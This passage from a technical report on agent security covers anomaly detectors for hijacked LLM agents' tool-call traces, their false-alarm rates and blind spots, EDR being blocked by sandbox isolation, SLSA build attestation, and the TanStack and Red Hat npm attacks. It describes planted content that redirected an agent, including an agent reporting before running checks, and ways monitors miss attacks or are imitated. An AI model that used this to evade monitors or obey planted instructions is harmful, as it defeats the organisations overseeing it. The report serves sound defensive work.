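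Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's production agent, which looks for software vulnerabilities. Testers planted content that changed the agent's workflow. In one case, the agent wrote its final report before running the checks the report was supposed to cover. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such deviations (94.3%). These traces were more realistic than the benchmark's, but Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for them, so it is unclear whether the company's staff could have handled the alarms.

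### What the text of tool calls adds

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) tested which parts of a trace help most in detecting attacks. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks. The detectors were mostly classifiers trained on both kinds of session.

One version received only metadata, such as the name of each tool and the length of its result. It reached an AUC of 0.640, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A version that received embeddings of the calls' inputs and results reached 0.917. Most of the attacks changed the calls' contents but not the sequence of tools, so the metadata held little evidence of them. An organisation that can't inspect the text of tool calls for privacy reasons would lose most of the benefit.

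The graph added very little. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 with the same embeddings and without using the links between calls. But in TraceAegis, the structure of the session was essential. Differences in the attacks tested probably explain much of this contrast, since half of TraceAegis's abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences. An organisation choosing between these designs would need to know which kind of attack it is more likely to face.

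Zavrak also found that a common way of testing detectors makes them look much better than they are. Researchers often split sessions at random between training and testing, so sessions of the same task appear in both. A detector can then learn which tools belong to which task without learning much about attacks. With a random split, the metadata detector's AUC was 0.898. When the test used only new tasks, the AUC fell by 25.8 percentage points, to the 0.640 reported above. The AUC of the detector with embeddings fell by 10.1 points.

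Small changes were hard to detect even with the full text. In one test run, the detector caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both a tool's input and its result, but only 36.8% of those that altered just the input, for example by swapping one file path for another. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost caught 64% of attacks and flagged 27% of harmless sessions.

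The RAS-Eval results may still be too favourable. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks targeted one of them. The detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style, and Zavrak could not rule this out.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000,000 agent sessions and attackers hijack 100 of them. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of the hijacked sessions, but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Less than 1% of the 10,094 alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take one person most of a working year.

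The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of sessions that attackers have hijacked, then

precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

When π is very small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate. In the example, a perfect detection rate would add only five real alarms and leave all 9,999 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

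Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 1999. In Axelsson's example, a small computer network produced a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the main limit on intrusion detection, and expected them to lead security staff to ignore the system.

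Most tests of agent detectors hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and of Zavrak's detector. In the test sets that mixed harmless and abnormal sessions, 16% to 86% were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then built a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879 and calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one.

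Some detectors have had far higher false positive rates. Zavrak cites a rate of 66.7% for the detector in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025), a language model trained on more than 80,000 examples and tested on 30 traces. It labelled 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious and the other five suspicious. It wrongly classed querying a database, making a PDF and then emailing a report as data theft. Because the test included only 15 harmless traces, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 42% to 85%.

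Del Rosario attributes the result to the training data, about 90% of which focused on attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and showing it examples, made no difference to the scores. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well other detectors might perform, but it shows how badly a shortage of harmless training examples can affect a detector.

The last two columns of the table are calculated by applying the precision formula to these published results. The calculations assume that each detector would perform as well in use as it did in its test.

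| Detector and test | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Real alarms if 2% of sessions are hijacked | Real alarms if 0.01% are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic (Liu and colleagues) | 96.3% | 3.3% | 37% | 0.3% |
| TraceAegis, procurement (Liu and colleagues) | 93.3% | 7.0% | 21% | 0.1% |
| XGBoost, RAS-Eval (Zavrak) | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% | 0.1% |
| XGBoost, ATBench (Zavrak) | 64.3% | 27.4% | 5% | 0.02% |
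| Trained language model (Del Rosario) | 60.0% | 66.7% | 2% | 0.01% |

At the lower hijack rate, used in the illustration, even the best result gives about 350 false alarms for each true alarm.

### Why agents are hard to profile

Forrest and colleagues chose programs whose range of behaviour was limited and stable. A program's code is mostly fixed, so its system calls occur at fixed places in the code. An agent's model chooses each step based on the user's request and whatever it has just read. A coding agent might fix a test and rewrite a database one day and use a newly installed tool the next, all legitimately, and much of this behaviour would be new.

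Abbasi and colleagues found that the detectors that did best on familiar tools fell behind weaker detectors when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test used tools from the training data. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this. The thresholds for flagging sessions also stopped working properly, which is harder to notice because a detector may still rank sessions fairly well while flagging far too many or too few.

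An update to the agent's model could suddenly shift the baseline if the new model uses different tools for the same job or calls them in a different order. None of the eleven evaluations tested this. Zavrak offers limited evidence that the shift may be modest, at least for metadata. A classifier given only metadata couldn't tell one model's harmless sessions from those of the seven others. The text of the calls may still differ between models, and it contained most of the evidence of an attack. An operator could relearn the baseline after each update, but would first have to collect new sessions and make sure they were harmless.

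An attack that uses only ordinary steps may not depart from the baseline. Anthropic reports that in both the Claude Cowork leak and the phishing exercise, the model's defences had nothing anomalous to catch. A detector could look for finer differences, such as an unfamiliar account key, but it would probably raise more false alarms.

Stolen identities are also hard to detect. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who used another person's account, and suggested profiling individual users to catch such intruders. Anderson's warning signs are weaker for agents, which may legitimately work at three in the morning and read thousands of files in a few minutes. A thief with an agent's credentials could also imitate its usual sequence of calls.

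Most of the evidence comes from artificial attacks, and detectors can learn to recognise traces of how the data was generated. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 sessions written by a language model, and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo. In each collection, superficial features such as repeated templates or fixed attack phrases were enough to separate attacks from harmless sessions.

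A monitor called AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either collection. For each tool call, a language model reads the original request and the earlier calls, then judges whether the agent has started working towards something the user didn't ask for. Like an action gate, AlignmentCheck compares actions with the request and needs no baseline of past behaviour. Most of its alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. With an open model and standard settings, its precision was 9.6% when 2% of sessions were hijacked.

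Better test data may take time. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with weaknesses in how agents handle input, and only 4.7% with weaknesses in their actions, such as tool misuse. Another gap is that only one of the eleven evaluations Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers.

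Many detectors also detect abnormal behaviour too late to prevent harm. Zavrak's needs the complete session to build its graph. Abbasi and colleagues score finished sessions too, and note that their detection rates count hijacks found afterwards, not actions prevented. By the time a session ends, the agent may have sent the data or made the payment. A detector could score sessions as they unfold, but it would have less evidence, and the first steps of a harmful session are often the same as those of a harmless one.

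### When isolation hides the agent

A detector also needs access to the agent's activity, which strong isolation can block. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their computers to watch for suspicious programs. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the security software out. The virtual machine showed up as a single process, and the software couldn't monitor the programs and files inside it.

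Anthropic partly addresses this problem by letting administrators export event logs and examine them afterwards, though it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may be enough for an investigation, but an organisation's security software can't use them to stop a program while it is running. This may be a reason for organisations whose rules require them to monitor every device not to use the product.

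The conflict is also one reason Cowork now runs local MCP servers outside its virtual machine. Anthropic found them harder to audit inside it.

Monitoring at a gateway avoids part of this conflict because the gateway can record tool calls from outside the sandbox. But its records don't show what a program does after a call starts it. Sensors inside the sandbox could fill this gap, but an attacker who takes over the sandbox might tamper with them. Sending their records out of the sandbox immediately would at least preserve the ones made before the takeover.

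### Where session monitoring helps most

Narrow, repetitive agents are the best candidates for anomaly detection. The clinic agent, the procurement agent and the company agent that looks for vulnerabilities all follow set workflows with few tools. When such an agent does something new, it is more likely to matter, and a reviewer can compare the new behaviour with a short list of normal sequences. Even then, the detector needs a very low false positive rate if the agent runs thousands of times a day.

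An operator can also run the detector on fewer sessions. Del Rosario proposes using simple rules to select risky operations, such as outside network calls and privilege changes, and running the detector only on those. This raises the share of attacks among the sessions it scores, but attacks the rules miss never reach the detector.

The other strong use is investigation after an incident. Zavrak and Del Rosario both recommend their detectors for this, since an alarm doesn't have to arrive in time to stop anything and an analyst can check the results. Attacks are also more common among sessions that investigators already have reason to suspect. Suppose 1,000 sessions read the same poisoned document and 100 of them were hijacked. The detector from the earlier illustration would flag 95 of the hijacked sessions and 9 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be real.

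The trace can also help investigators find the cause. In the technology company's exercise, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the logs of each attacked run: the agent fetched outside content, a local setting changed, and then the order of the calls changed. An investigator who saw that pattern would know which file to remove and which setting to restore.

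## How build attestation works

Sandboxes, detectors and gates are software, so they protect an agent only if they run the code their developers wrote. An attacker who got malicious code into an egress proxy could send data anywhere, regardless of which domains an administrator had approved. Anderson's rule that a reference monitor must be tamper-proof therefore applies to building and delivering the monitor as well as running it.

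The same goes for the agent. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) describe an agent as a model, a harness, tools and servers, and an attack can come through any of them. They point out that isolation and tool access are properties of the harness, so an AI company can't secure them by training the model to behave safely. Most of these parts also depend on packages, reusable software that other people publish, and a coding agent adds more whenever it installs a library.

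### From source code to a signed package

Suppose an agent is about to install the charting library from the earlier README example. The library's developers keep its source code in a public repository, where each saved version is a commit. To make a release, they turn one commit into a package, the file that users install. This step, called the build, may compile the code or add generated files. They then upload the package to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript.

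npm and similar registries don't build the packages they distribute. As Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, explain, developers build packages on their own computers or on hosted services, so the registry has no authoritative record of how anyone made them. An attacker can tamper with the build, or steal a developer's credentials and upload a malicious package directly. In recent incidents of both kinds, the published package differed from the source code that people had reviewed.

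Attestation ties the package to its source. The build service calculates the package's cryptographic digest, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing a single byte produces a different digest, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same one. The service then puts the digest into an in-toto statement. in-toto is a framework for signed claims about the steps in making software, and its statements have three parts:

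- The subject identifies the package by its digest.
- The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, such as build provenance.
- The predicate contains the claim. For build provenance, this includes the build platform, the source repository and the settings used.

The service must also sign the statement. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) defines signing broadly, as any mechanism that verifiably binds an identity to content. Traditionally, developers kept one private key for years, and anyone who stole it could sign packages in their name.

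Sigstore, a public signing service, replaces that key with a temporary one. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) outlines the process. The release workflow, an automated script on the build service, proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which issues a short-lived certificate linking the temporary key to that identity. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states that the certificate for a GitHub workflow contains the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The workflow signs the statement, and Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a public transparency log where entries can be added but not changed. Developers can search the log for signatures they don't recognise.

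The log doesn't record how the package reached its users. If someone uploads the same signed package to two registries, both copies have identical signatures.

### What the consumer checks

An attestation protects nobody until someone checks it. The table puts the checks in order, drawing mainly on SLSA's *Build* guidance for verifying packages.

| Check | What the consumer's software does | What it rules out |
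|---|---|---|
| Digest | Calculates the package's digest and compares it with the one in the statement | A package that someone altered or swapped after the build |
| Signature | Checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry | A statement that someone forged or edited |
| Signer | Compares the identity in the certificate with the expected one | A genuine signature from an attacker's own workflow |
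| Source and builder | Compares the repository, build platform and settings with expected values | A package built from an unofficial copy of the source, on an unapproved platform or with harmful settings |
| Local policy | Applies the organisation's own rules, such as a minimum SLSA level | A genuine package that the organisation has chosen not to accept |

SLSA's guidance puts the signature check before the digest check, but the order doesn't matter because both must pass. The two checks offer little protection without the later ones, because anyone can create a project, build a malicious package in it and obtain a valid Sigstore signature. For the signature check, *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes software that confirms the certificate comes from a recognised authority and requests proof from the log that the entry exists.

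The consumer also has to know what provenance to expect, and SLSA suggests several ways to find out. The developers can declare the right repository and settings. In Go, the consumer can get the source location from the package's name. Otherwise, the consumer can accept the first version and raise an alert if a later one has different provenance. When Santos-Grueiro tested this last method by comparing the full signing identity, it raised at least one alert for 125 of 165 packages (75.8%), largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag, which can change with every release. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

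None of these checks helps if the agent requests the wrong package. Language models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names. The attacker's package could then pass every check, because it did come from the attacker's repository.

The registry can run the checks when a developer uploads a package. This protects all its users, but if the registry itself is compromised, only a check outside it protects them. A company can also check software just before running it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes admission controllers, which can inspect a program's attestations and stop it from starting on the company's servers. An operator could use one to check that a sandbox or egress proxy came from the expected build.

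### SLSA's build levels

Even a correctly signed statement is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it. SLSA's *Build* track grades these systems.

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Prevents mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
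| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects its signing secrets | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 helps when a thief steals a developer's upload password. The thief can publish a package, but can't produce authentic provenance from the developer's repository with the password alone. Level 2 doesn't protect the build from code that runs inside it, though, and a build often runs code from many dependencies. Malicious code in one of them might read the signing credential from memory or leave altered files in a shared cache for a later build to use.

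SLSA Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one build from influencing another, even within the same project, and to keep the build's own steps from reaching the signing secrets. According to SLSA, users of Level 3 provenance have to trust the platform rather than each developer, as they would at Level 2. They are still exposed to a malicious insider at the platform. *Kettle* (2026) proposes to reduce this dependence on the platform with evidence rooted in the build machine's hardware, which users could check without inspecting the provider's internal systems.

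The provenance built into npm meets only Level 2, so it lacks the isolation that Level 3 requires. In May 2026, attackers exploited this gap to publish malicious TanStack packages with valid attestations. Developers on GitHub can work towards Level 3 by using a shared build workflow instead of writing their own, but their users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

Many older texts describe four SLSA levels. In the early drafts, *Requirements* combined rules for builds and source code on a single scale, with two-person code review at Level 4. Version 1.0 kept only the build rules and stopped at Level 3. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* still described the old Level 4 in May 2026. A Build Level 4 is still only an idea for a future version.

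### Evidence about the source code

Version 1.2 of SLSA brought source code back as a separate *Source* track with its own four levels. Level 1 requires a project to use version control. Level 2 adds a history that developers can't rewrite and a tamper-resistant record of each change. Level 3 requires the code-hosting platform to continuously enforce the project's own rules, such as a rule that new code must pass its tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

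Coding agents don't fit easily into Level 4. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent can't be one of the two reviewers. A project may let a "trusted robot" skip review if no single person can influence its identity or its code. This condition doesn't cover the text the robot reads, so a coding agent could meet it and still follow instructions planted in a bug report.

Few organisations have time to check all this evidence for every package they use. Instead, a verifier they trust can examine the source, build and other attestations and publish a verification summary, a single signed result such as the SLSA level the package reached. Organisations then check only the summary, so they depend on the verifier's competence and honesty.

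### Rebuilding a package to check it

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same source, tools and instructions gives an identical file. An independent rebuilder can then test a package without trusting the original build service. If malicious code altered the original build, a clean rebuild should produce a different file. Consumers can also install the rebuilder's copy. But SLSA warns that an attacker might compromise several rebuilders at once if they all run the same vulnerable software.

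A rebuilder has to find the right commit, tools and instructions before it can repeat a build. Solarin and colleagues call a package verifiable only if an outsider can recover all three, starting from the published package. They tried this automatically on 34,005 packages from four registries. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical or differed only in things like timestamps, documentation and packaging details. The table shows their results for packages without provenance. The last column is the product of the two before it.

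| Registry (language) | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | All packages tried that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These rates exclude packages with no public repository to rebuild from, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. But a better rebuilding tool might match more of the packages that failed.

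Most mismatches probably have innocent causes. Solarin and colleagues studied 134 packages that weren't identical to their rebuilds. Of the causes they identified, 61% were different versions of build tools or dependencies, source changes made by the release workflow, or extra files the workflow had generated. For instance, the developers of one Python package had used version 3.2.3 of a tool, and the rebuild used version 3.2.6 because the source didn't specify a version. An organisation that treated every mismatch as an attack would get many false alarms, as would one that relies on anomaly detection.

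Provenance helps rebuilders only a little. It identifies the source, but usually not every tool version, and sometimes it points to the commit that triggered the release instead of the later one that went into the package. Solarin and colleagues found packages with provenance much easier to verify than others, but when they ignored the provenance and guessed the commit for the same packages, the share they could verify fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. These packages were easier to verify mostly because the projects that publish provenance have better build practices.

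Google runs a rebuilding service called OSS Rebuild, which relies partly on instructions for particular packages. Of 600 widely used packages, it matched 158 and the researchers' own tool matched 331. The researchers tested only one version of Google's tool and may not have set it up as well as Google would.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or component list, is most useful after someone discovers a flaw in a common component. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in a widely used logging library that attackers exploited for years. A company with bills of materials for all its software could search them for that library.

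Provenance is a poor substitute for this search because SLSA doesn't require a complete list of dependencies or their version numbers. A bill of materials can't show that a product came from its stated source. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own framework to the safety rules that make the label credible.

Neither record identifies the agent that wrote a piece of code. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that links each commit to the agent sessions, models and tools used to produce it. They have published the design but not yet any results from using it.

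### What valid evidence leaves open

A package can pass every check, with provenance from a Level 3 platform, and still be dangerous.

The source code may be harmful. In the XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, a contributor gradually gained the trust of a volunteer project, obtained the right to change its code and added a backdoor. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on the affected code, according to Enyedi. Anyone with such access can put harmful code through the official build, and the resulting provenance will be accurate. Two-person review makes this harder, but a second reviewer can miss a well-hidden backdoor.

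The package's dependencies may also be unsafe, since a SLSA level covers only the package itself. A Level 3 package can contain a library with no provenance. SLSA's designers chose this because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had. A consumer can check each dependency separately, but the chain eventually reaches something without provenance, such as the compiler used to build the compiler.

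Attestation also doesn't cover what a program does when it runs. A genuine sandbox can have a flaw that lets data out, and a genuine agent can follow a planted instruction or do more than its user asked. The statement itself may also be wrong. Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the statement, but not that its claims are true or complete.

### How many packages have provenance

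Solarin and colleagues report that in 2026 between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages on Crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems had provenance for their latest version, depending on the registry. Their count includes trusted publishing records, which show that an approved workflow uploaded the package.

Santos-Grueiro found provenance for much higher shares of npm packages, 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Both samples were limited to packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, which excluded the many packages that developers rarely update. An agent that mostly installs popular, active packages will therefore find provenance more often than the registry-wide figures suggest.

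Of 188 packages that had once published a stable release with provenance or a similar attestation, 19 later published one without it. *npms defaults are bad* (2026) criticises npm for not alerting users when a project stops using trusted publishing, even though the same change would appear if an attacker had taken over the developer's account.

### How often anyone checks it

npm doesn't make its provenance check part of installation. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes a separate command for it, and npm's *Verifying registry signatures* tells users to install their packages before running that command. By then, a malicious package may already have run code on the user's computer.

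Since November 2025, pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, has offered an optional setting that refuses any package version with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use the setting. Private repositories would add to this number.

The setting sometimes blocks legitimate software. It blocked installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. More than a third of the repositories had exceptions to the rule.

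The pnpm setting also misses most attacks. Only 17.5% of the 1,654 attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had earlier evidence for pnpm to compare with. In a closer study of 12 incidents, the setting flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence. In most cases, provenance from their own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks what kind of evidence a package has, not whether it comes from the expected source. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41.

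Agents rarely deal with signatures when they work on release automation. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that agents made to release and build automation files, and only 23 mentioned a tool for verifying signatures. None of the 23 removed or weakened a check, and seven added one. This is limited evidence about the projects' security, since they may have had checks in files that the agents didn't touch.

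Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked agents to install six research programs in 1,920 trials. Some copies had no added evidence, and others had a valid signature, attestation, bill of materials or statement of official channels. Some had a signature or attestation from the wrong signer, as a hijacked release might. The agents opened any of this evidence before installing in only 9 trials and never ran a command to verify it, so forged evidence worked as well as genuine evidence.

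More capable models didn't solve the problem. In a smaller added test, the most capable model cost about a dollar per trial and verified nothing. The agents were asked only to install the software, and from a local copy rather than a registry, so the trials don't show how well they would check a package if a user told them to. Requiring approval before each command didn't lead to any verification either, and Shan concludes that developers should build verification into the harness.

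## Malicious packages with valid attestations

In May and June 2026, attackers twice published malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Both times the attestations were accurate, because the packages came from the real repositories of the projects they were named after. But the attackers gained access in different ways, so a fix that would have stopped one set of packages might not have stopped the other.

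### TanStack, 11 May

TanStack is an open-source project that makes libraries for building websites. One of the affected packages has over 12.7 million weekly downloads, according to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each, at 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. At about 19:50, an outside researcher posted a detailed analysis on the project's public issue page and alerted npm. The maintainers began responding ten minutes later, and by about 21:00 they had checked all 295 of their packages. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, so it learned of the attack from outsiders.

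Removing the packages took longer. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack could only mark most of the versions as deprecated and ask npm to remove the files. TanStack says the malicious versions stayed installable for hours longer as a result.

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the provenance of one malicious version. The provenance correctly listed TanStack's repository, the project's own release workflow, its main branch and GitHub's hosted build machines, because malicious code running inside the genuine release build had published the packages under that build's identity. A consumer who compared the digest, signature, signer, source and builder with the expected values would have found nothing wrong.

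SLSA's analysis found that the platform did not isolate builds from one another and that code inside a build could reach the identity used for signing. TanStack had also let code from outside contributors run with the project's own privileges, a mistake that SLSA's levels don't cover.

The malicious code was a worm. According to OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), it ran during installation and searched for cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and the private keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It then spread itself by publishing infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, plus some Python packages.

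Two of the infected devices belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, which also held certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but replaced them and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes another downstream case, which affected the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

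### Level 2, not Level 3

Kurmi and Unit 42 both wrote that the TanStack packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. If so, the highest build level would have failed against a real attack.

The SLSA project rejects this account. The signatures were valid, but the build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires, and npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A valid signature doesn't by itself establish a SLSA level. The provenance names the build platform, and the consumer has to find out which level that platform meets.

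The SLSA project has an interest in defending Level 3, its top level, but its published requirements support that defence because Level 3 rules out both weaknesses the attackers used. The attack therefore exploited a known limit of Level 2 and doesn't show how well Level 3 would resist attacks.

Unit 42 also blames a publishing rule that trusted the whole repository instead of only a particular workflow on a protected branch. This explanation doesn't fit the TanStack evidence. The provenance lists the release workflow on the main branch, so the same packages would have passed a stricter rule. The explanation fits the Red Hat incident much better.

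### Red Hat, 1 June

Three weeks later, attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages that the software company Red Hat uses to build the web console for its cloud services. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 90 malicious versions.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the incident to 29 May and a GitHub account that attackers had compromised through a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The first malicious packages appeared at about 10:55 UTC on 1 June. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), written during the attack, found three waves of releases by 14:24 and further activity from the same account until 20:24.

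Several security companies noticed the packages that day. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) reported at 13:00 that all but two of the malicious versions then known were gone. Removing them had not blocked the account that was publishing them, and the attackers began another wave 44 minutes later.

The attestations were again accurate, and recorded the right repository, the commit, the workflow file and the branch. This time the branch should have raised suspicion, because the attackers had published from temporary branches. The nine that BoostSecurity recovered had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds. The attestations that made the packages look trustworthy also contained evidence of the attack, and they were in a public log.

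npm accepted the packages through trusted publishing, which lets an approved workflow publish without a stored password. npm checks the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename, but it doesn't check the branch unless the project has set up an optional restriction. BoostSecurity concludes that Red Hat had not done so, although it inferred this from what npm accepted and could not see the settings. Red Hat's main branch required reviewed changes, and that protection held. The attackers simply didn't need the main branch.

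The failure was in controlling which branches may publish. The attackers could run their own build with a legitimate identity, so poor isolation between builds played no part.

The damage seems to have been smaller than in May. Wiz estimated that the packages normally had about 80,000 downloads a week, while Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports a count of 116,991 from the security company Aikido. Neither figure shows how many machines were infected. Red Hat found no product that contained a compromised version. It had not released the console during the attack, and its release process removes scripts that run at installation. It closed the incident on 17 June.

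### Which remedies would have worked

The table applies each proposed remedy to both incidents. SLSA and BoostSecurity made some of these assessments, and the others are inferences from their accounts.

| Remedy | TanStack packages | Red Hat packages |
|---|---|---|
| Check for the expected builder, repository and workflow | Accepted | Accepted |
| The same check, plus an approved release branch | Accepted | Rejected |
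| Level 3 isolation | Attack prevented | Accepted |
| Source attestations that show review | Accepted | Rejected |
| Independent rebuild from reviewed source | Mismatch found | Mismatch found |
| One-day delay before installing | Installation avoided | Installation avoided |
| Alert on packages published during failed builds | Detected within minutes | Probably not detected |

#### Expected-builder checks

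SLSA acknowledges that the TanStack packages would have passed an expected-builder check, since the builder, repository and workflow were the usual ones. In the Red Hat case, the attackers matched each repository's workflow filename.

Checking the branch as well would have exposed the Red Hat packages. BoostSecurity recommends that consumers confirm that the project uses the branch or tag for releases, and that projects allow publishing only from a protected branch. A consumer should compare the branch with an approved list rather than with the previous release's branch, because Santos-Grueiro's test showed that the branch often changes between legitimate releases.

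#### Level 3 isolation

Level 3 isolation would have removed the weakness the TanStack attackers exploited. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack has since turned off its shared build caches, which is a cruder step in the same direction.

Isolation would not have helped Red Hat, because the attackers controlled both the source and the build instructions. A Level 3 attestation would have recorded the temporary branch as accurately as the Level 2 one did, and consumers would still have had to look at the attestation.

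#### Source attestations

Source attestations, by contrast, could have helped at Red Hat but not at TanStack. The attackers' commits at Red Hat had bypassed code review, so a consumer who required evidence of review would have rejected the packages. TanStack's release builds started after maintainers merged ordinary, harmless changes, so an attestation would have truthfully confirmed that the source was clean. A project would therefore need both remedies, and its users would need to check both.

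#### Independent rebuilding

An independent rebuilder could have caught both attacks, since the malicious code was not in the reviewed source. Rebuilding the TanStack packages on separate machines would have produced clean copies. Kurmi compared a clean and a malicious version of one package and found the malicious one was 3.7 times as large once unpacked and had 23 extra files. These differences are a much clearer sign of tampering than ordinary mismatches, many of which come from small differences in tool versions.

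In the Red Hat case, whether a rebuild would have exposed the malware depends on which source the rebuilder used. Wiz found that the packages didn't match the corresponding repositories, so a rebuild from the main branch would have differed from the published packages. But a rebuilder that followed the provenance to the attackers' commit and repeated the build instructions there might have reproduced the malware and reported a match.

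Rebuilding also takes time, and a mismatch comes too late to protect anyone who has already installed the package. Rebuilding works best when consumers delay installing new releases or install only the rebuilder's copies.

#### A delay before installing

Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out both sets of packages. Researchers reported the TanStack attack within about half an hour, and npm had removed the malicious Red Hat versions by the evening of 1 June. OpenAI was introducing a minimum age for new packages when the TanStack attack happened, but its two infected devices had not yet received the setting. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download.

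Delaying installation of new releases doesn't rely on signatures, so it can work even when every attestation is valid, provided somebody else finds the problem during the wait. TanStack admits it was lucky in this respect, because the malicious code broke the project's tests and reused known techniques. A less noticeable attack could go undetected for longer than a one-day delay. Consumers also need a way to install urgent security fixes sooner, and an attacker could try to pass off a malicious release as one.

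#### Alerts on failed builds

Both TanStack release builds failed their tests and skipped the normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. According to SLSA, an alert on this contradiction would have detected the attack within minutes. The first build ended eight seconds after the first packages appeared and more than five minutes before the second set did. An automatic alert could therefore have reached the maintainers almost half an hour before the researcher's report, possibly in time to stop the second set.

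The alert would still have come after the packages were public, and it depended on the attackers breaking the tests by mistake. The Red Hat attackers used a minimal workflow whose only real purpose was to publish, and none of the accounts mentions a failed run. An alert on releases from unfamiliar branches would have suited that case better.

#### Human approval

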